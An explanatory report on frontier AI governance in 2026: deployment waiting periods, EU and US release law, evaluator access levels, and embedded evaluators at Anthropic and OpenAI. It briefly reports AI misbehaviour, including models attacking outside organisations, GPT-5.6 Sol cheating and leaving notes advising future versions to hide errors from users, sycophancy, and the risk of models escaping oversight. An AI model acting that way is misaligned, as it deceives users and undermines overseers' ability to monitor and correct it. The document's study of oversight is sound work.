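By waiting, the developer would lose some of the benefit of its newest model, which may be considerable if the model writes software or helps with research. Competitors that did not wait would gain an advantage. Waiting would also delay what the developer learns from monitored use by its own staff. Such use has revealed problems that evaluations missed. The developer could still learn some of this during the wait if staff used the model for realistic work in a contained environment.

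That exception would need careful wording, because an engineer could ask a model to improve training code and call the work a test of the model's research skills. Anthropic's wait covers only using a model to improve future AI, so staff could use the model for other work, even if that work gave it access to sensitive systems.

Further training during the wait creates another difficulty, because repairing a fault changes the model's fingerprint. Restarting the wait would discourage repairs, but letting it continue would allow a developer to file an early checkpoint and make it much more capable before the wait ended. A rule might allow small changes that the auditor had reviewed. The auditor would also need some way to see which models the developer was running, since the developer could fail to file one.

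Commercial release could open a larger gap, because a company that waited 90 days before using a model for its own research might sell it after 60. Its competitors could then use the model to build better AI a month before its own researchers could. To slow the whole field, the wait would also have to apply to customers' research or to the release itself.

### Release in European and American law

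The European Union's AI Act ties most duties for model developers to "placing on the market", which means first making a model available on the EU market. The model can be free, as long as it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. A release to a few European companies can therefore count, even if the public has no access.

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models that developers create and use solely for scientific research. Under the Act's preamble, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal use either, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. People could dispute whether the Act covers a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't plan to sell but which affected people outside the company.

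One duty under the EU AI Act can arise before a model's release. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that amount or of learning that the model will reach it. The notice doesn't have to include safety test results.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to report on a model's risks by the time they place the model on the market, and to run lighter tests during development at points they choose. The code's guideline of at least 20 business days for full evaluations applies to "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as miclchen quotes it. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives the same minimum as often necessary for substantially new systems.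 The code's wording allows a shorter period, so the 20 days are a guide to adequate testing rather than a compulsory wait.

The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before a launch.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers without triggering the deployment rules.

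A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the law gives it no power to approve or refuse a launch.

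The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model escapes human oversight. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and they do not go to the public. Because they describe assessments the developer has made, a company that assesses these risks less carefully has less to report.

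Developers have started to cover internal use in the documents they publish under these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law in most respects. The main difference in its trigger is the timing of incident reports. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California.

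### A worked timeline

Suppose a large company finishes training a model on day 0. Staff start using it on day 5, and customers in Europe and California get access on day 60. The model is significantly more capable than any before it and exceeds both laws' computing thresholds. On day 20, the company determines that its internal use poses significantly greater risks than those of earlier models. It sent its last Risk Report and its last internal-use summary to California on day −10.

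The table shows when each rule would first require evidence if it applied to this company. The training-run assessment and Wang's waiting period are only proposals.

| Rule or proposal | What makes evidence due | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety case for training | Reinforcement learning | Before day 0 |
| Apollo's training-run assessment | Training | During training, with no fixed date |
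| OpenAI's review between stages | The move to internal use | Day 5, then day 60 for the launch |
| Wang's waiting period | A fingerprint filed with an auditor | Fingerprint on day 0; staff use from day 10 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No evidence required | Use in building later models from day 14 |
| Anthropic's analysis of an internal model | The determination on day 20 | Day 50 |
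| Anthropic's analysis of a released model | Launch | Day 60 |
| EU code of practice | Placing on the market | Day 60 |
| California's transparency report | Deployment | Day 60 |
| California's internal-use summary | Three months since the last one | About day 80 |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Three to six months since the last one | Between about day 80 and day 170 |

Twenty business days take four weeks, so evaluators would need the model by about day 32 to finish before the launch. By then, staff would have been using it for almost four weeks. To finish before internal use, evaluators would have to start more than three weeks before training ends, using a checkpoint that might differ considerably from the final model.

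When public evidence is due depends heavily on when the company judges the internal risk significantly greater. If it had made that judgement on day 5, its public analysis would have been due on day 35. If it had never made it, Anthropic's policy would not have required public evidence until the launch.

A model that is not significantly more capable could go much longer without appearing in a Risk Report. The company could publish a report on day 85 with a coverage date of day 55, leaving out a model it launched on day 60. The next report might not appear for another six months. California's transparency report would still be due at launch, but it would not have to cover everything that a Risk Report does.

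Suppose instead that the company cancelled the launch on day 55, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. California would no longer require a transparency report, and the company would not owe the EU a report because it had never placed the model on the market. Under Anthropic's rule, the analysis due on day 50 would already be public. California would still receive any assessment of internal use at about day 80, but by then staff could have been using the model for 75 days.

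## Who runs the tests and who decides on release

Nearly every deadline in that timeline depends on the company's judgment of its own model. Outsiders can check that judgment only if they have some power over the evaluation. Four powers matter: to access the model, to choose the tests, to publish the results and to stop a release. An evaluator can have some of these without the others, so it might have extensive access to a model but need the developer's permission to publish anything about it.

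The table shows who usually holds each power in four arrangements. "Contracted" covers anyone who tests under a signed agreement, whether or not the developer pays them.

| | See the model | Choose the tests | Publish the results | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In-house teams and boards** | Full access | Company staff | Management decides | Management, sometimes with the board |
| **Contracted evaluators** | Usually by sending requests, for days or weeks | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Often only with the developer's approval | No |
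| **Government institutes** | What the developer agrees to provide | The institute | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | No |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Some or most of what staff can see | The evaluator, within a scope that varies widely | The evaluator, after any redactions | No |

### Degrees of access

Seeing a model can mean anything from asking it questions to examining its internal calculations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model from information about it and time to test it. They describe three levels of access to the model itself:

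- Black-box access: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next piece of text.
- White-box access: the evaluator can examine all the internal calculations and train the model further.

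Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer 0.5% of the time. With black-box access, an evaluator would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could read the 0.5% from a single attempt, as long as the model answers without reasoning first. With white-box access, the evaluator could also train away the model's refusals instead of trusting the developer's helpful-only version.

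Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three overall levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than the last. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which might suit a model whose release depends on the results. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the standards the code mentions, but this is their own interpretation.

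Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss or exaggerate a danger, but it also gives them more to leak. For example, log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. The paper recommends precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators can also be targets for theft, and one with an employee's access would be a more attractive target. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other, though METR believed that they had obtained nothing sensitive.

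### In-house teams and boards

A company's own testers can examine a model throughout its training and repeat a test whenever they like. But they work for a company that wants to sell the model, so developers have set up committees to review the test results before launch.

In 2025, OpenAI put all its safety governance under its internal Safety Advisory Group and gave the group's leaders one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Under that year's version of OpenAI's safety framework, the group made recommendations and the company's leaders made the decisions.

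OpenAI's board has its own Safety and Security Committee. CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* reported in 2024 that it would become an independent oversight committee. OpenAI said at the time that the committee and the full board could together delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, lists this duty among 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. In principle, the directors can't weigh lost sales against a safety concern, but outsiders would find it hard to check what the directors considered. In November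 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve the response to a Risk Report only if that response relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument. The trust can also choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, so most of its influence over releases is indirect.

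A trust or board that depends on management for its evidence may struggle to challenge a decision. An outside review gives it a second opinion. Anthropic's scaling policy sets rules for how reviewers are selected, what access they get and what they review. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report and published its conclusions on October 20 and November 5. These reviews came at least seven weeks after the report, so they were more useful for later decisions than for any launch in August.

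A reviewer may also see evidence that the public can't. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic had shared some of this material with METR in other projects. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out, so readers had to trust both organisations on that point.

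### Contracted evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards. Checking these claims gives an evaluator a clear question to answer, but the developer's claims may leave out the most important problem.

Contracted evaluators often need permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and stated at the top of its results that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve them. METR still reported how often Sol cheated, but readers can't know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

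The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which unpublished information METR could disclose. METR gave each company a private report, then wrote the public one itself.

Evaluators also try to limit financial conflicts. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research does not let employees evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest.

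Under either policy, evaluators need the developer's cooperation. An evaluator that refuses payment still has to ask for access to the next model, and a company can choose a less critical evaluator. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided because evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

### Government institutes

Government institutes can test models without relying on developers for business. In 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute later became CAISI. Anthropic lists CAISI and Britain's AISI among the organisations that have tested its models.

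The institutes choose much of what they test. AISI, for example, sets its own priorities, including misuse. It suggests testing a model when it exceeds the previous best results on general benchmarks, even during training. AISI has also published results that a developer considered unrepresentative of its product, such as those on GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy.

Disclosure norms still vary. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website, attributes this partly to the different interests of developers, outside evaluators, governments and independent researchers, and proposes principles they could all follow.

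The institutes depend on developers for access, and a voluntary agreement can leave them with very little time to test, as happened to AISI with Claude Opus 4.6. Political changes can also affect them. In 2025, the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name.

The British and American institutes can't veto a release, but governments have other ways to restrict a model. US export controls, for example, led Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Mythos 5. A government could use an institute's findings to justify such controls, though ministers or officials, not the testers, would make the decision.

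### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can study training records, staff conversations and other material that a contracted tester rarely sees. The idea predates the incidents of 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) credits Anthropic with giving employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research.

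OpenAI piloted external review from July 21 to August 11, 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had removed.

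On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed bringing evaluators into AI companies with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Late that month, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. NPR reports that they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

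The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so companies have a lot of freedom in how they carry it out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded evaluations support its commitments under the accord.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving METR employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, give the main terms. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

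| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | 6 | 6 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Duration** | Not stated | 4 months | Not stated | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended in early 2027 | Not stated |
| **Scope** | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
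| **Publication** | Without prior approval | Two reports | Not stated | Nothing about models used only internally | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some design details | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
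| **Power to stop a release** | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

METR has the broadest role of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The researchers can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed from a report and whether they think the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. Some, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. A middle group receives more information than they do and can publish without approval.

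Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI already had a warning sign during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

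Apollo's access does not fit neatly into Charnock and colleagues' levels. Apollo can send requests to checkpoints, which by itself is black-box access, but it will also receive code, training data, and records of the model's attempts and rewards. Those records may be more useful than access to the model's internal calculations for studying how training shaped its motives.

OpenAI can restrict information in two separate ways, which makes press accounts of what it may withhold easy to misread. It can keep information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its reports, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to use either power merely to hide unfavourable findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*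 (2026) mentions the reasons for withholding information but not this promise. The promise is hard to enforce because an unfavourable finding may also contain trade secrets.

Apollo's main protection is that it can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It needs a formal statement from OpenAI before it can publish something it learned only from talking to employees. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

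None of these evaluators can stop a release, but publishing their findings can give the company more to lose by going ahead. For example, if METR found before a launch that Anthropic had ignored its own safety rules, it could say so publicly without Anthropic's permission, and customers or regulators might respond. This works only if METR finishes in time. Transluce may also get a closer view of OpenAI's release decisions in 2027, when it expects to receive information on how the company uses test results to make them.

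### Objections to the embedded schemes

#### Small teams

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the scheme "the best news I've seen all week", but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared the scheme to the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them.

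The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports Krell's concern. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they admitted that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. But small teams can find serious flaws. One METR researcher found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, and the two researchers at OpenAI did the same there. A team of six can therefore show that a company has a problem, but if the team finds none, that would be weak evidence that none exists.

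#### The September pledge

Critics were harsher about OpenAI's scheme, because Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

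OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, and they rebut the claim that the scheme is worthless. They do not show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, since few employees work under such limits. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

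thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but also concluded that the scheme fell short of the pledge. He noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This may be the most important omission, because an outsider with good access to a model can still miss a company's decision to ignore a test result.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator. But different tasks may need different access.

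#### Dependence on the developer

Both companies could end their schemes or decline to renew them. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports, which makes it harder to interfere with a particular finding, but METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to continue. A company might also prefer an evaluator that has other reasons to please it.

Before it announced METR's access, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled its standards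 for access, reporting and funding, and was discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money.

OpenAI may have a similar conflict with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire had declined. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. This makes Goodfire a weaker source of independent assurance, though its research is no less useful to OpenAI's engineers.

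#### The dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigators. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to the Safety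 and Security Committee, the three dismissed researchers warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

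Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI may be unable to describe the information without revealing it, but outsiders cannot check the accusation without a description. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything that nobody has explicitly approved. Clear written rules on what staff can share would reduce this problem and also protect the company from real leaks.

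Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, since METR was among the four evaluators it chose in November. All three researchers still considered the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge and thought the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide problems.

### Developers without products

A developer can avoid launch pressure by postponing sales or by not relying on them. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started with two partners in June 2024, announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing before then. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, relies on donations instead of product sales.

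Safe Superintelligence's researchers could spend a year on a safety problem without missing a launch date or disappointing customers. In return, the company gave up years of revenue. Investors had reportedly provided about $3 billion by spring 2025, which had to pay for staff and computing power until the company had something to sell. Investors expect a return eventually, so the commercial pressure may only be delayed.

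The company also gave up evidence from users. It would have no customer conversations to use in a deployment simulation, and no outside users to notice a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy. If it kept to its plan, its first release would be the largest possible jump in ability, with no weaker product to learn from. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that the company's plan might change.

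Having no product can also reduce outside scrutiny. A company that never releases a model has no launch to trigger a system card or California's transparency report. Without revenue, it would also fall below the $500 million threshold for California's rules on large developers, even if its staff used a very capable model every day. Its own managers would hold all four powers over evaluation unless they chose to share them.

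LawZero takes a different approach to the danger of unreleased models. It began with about $30 million in donations and set out to build "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. One proposal is to use it as a safeguard for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability was too high.

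LawZero can choose this research without considering whether customers would prefer an agent that does their work for them. But its $30 million budget is small compared with those of the companies whose agents it hopes to make safer. It would also need realistic records of what those agents do, including rare and harmful actions, to measure how often its system blocks the wrong actions. Those companies hold most of the records, so LawZero would face much the same access problem as METR and Apollo.
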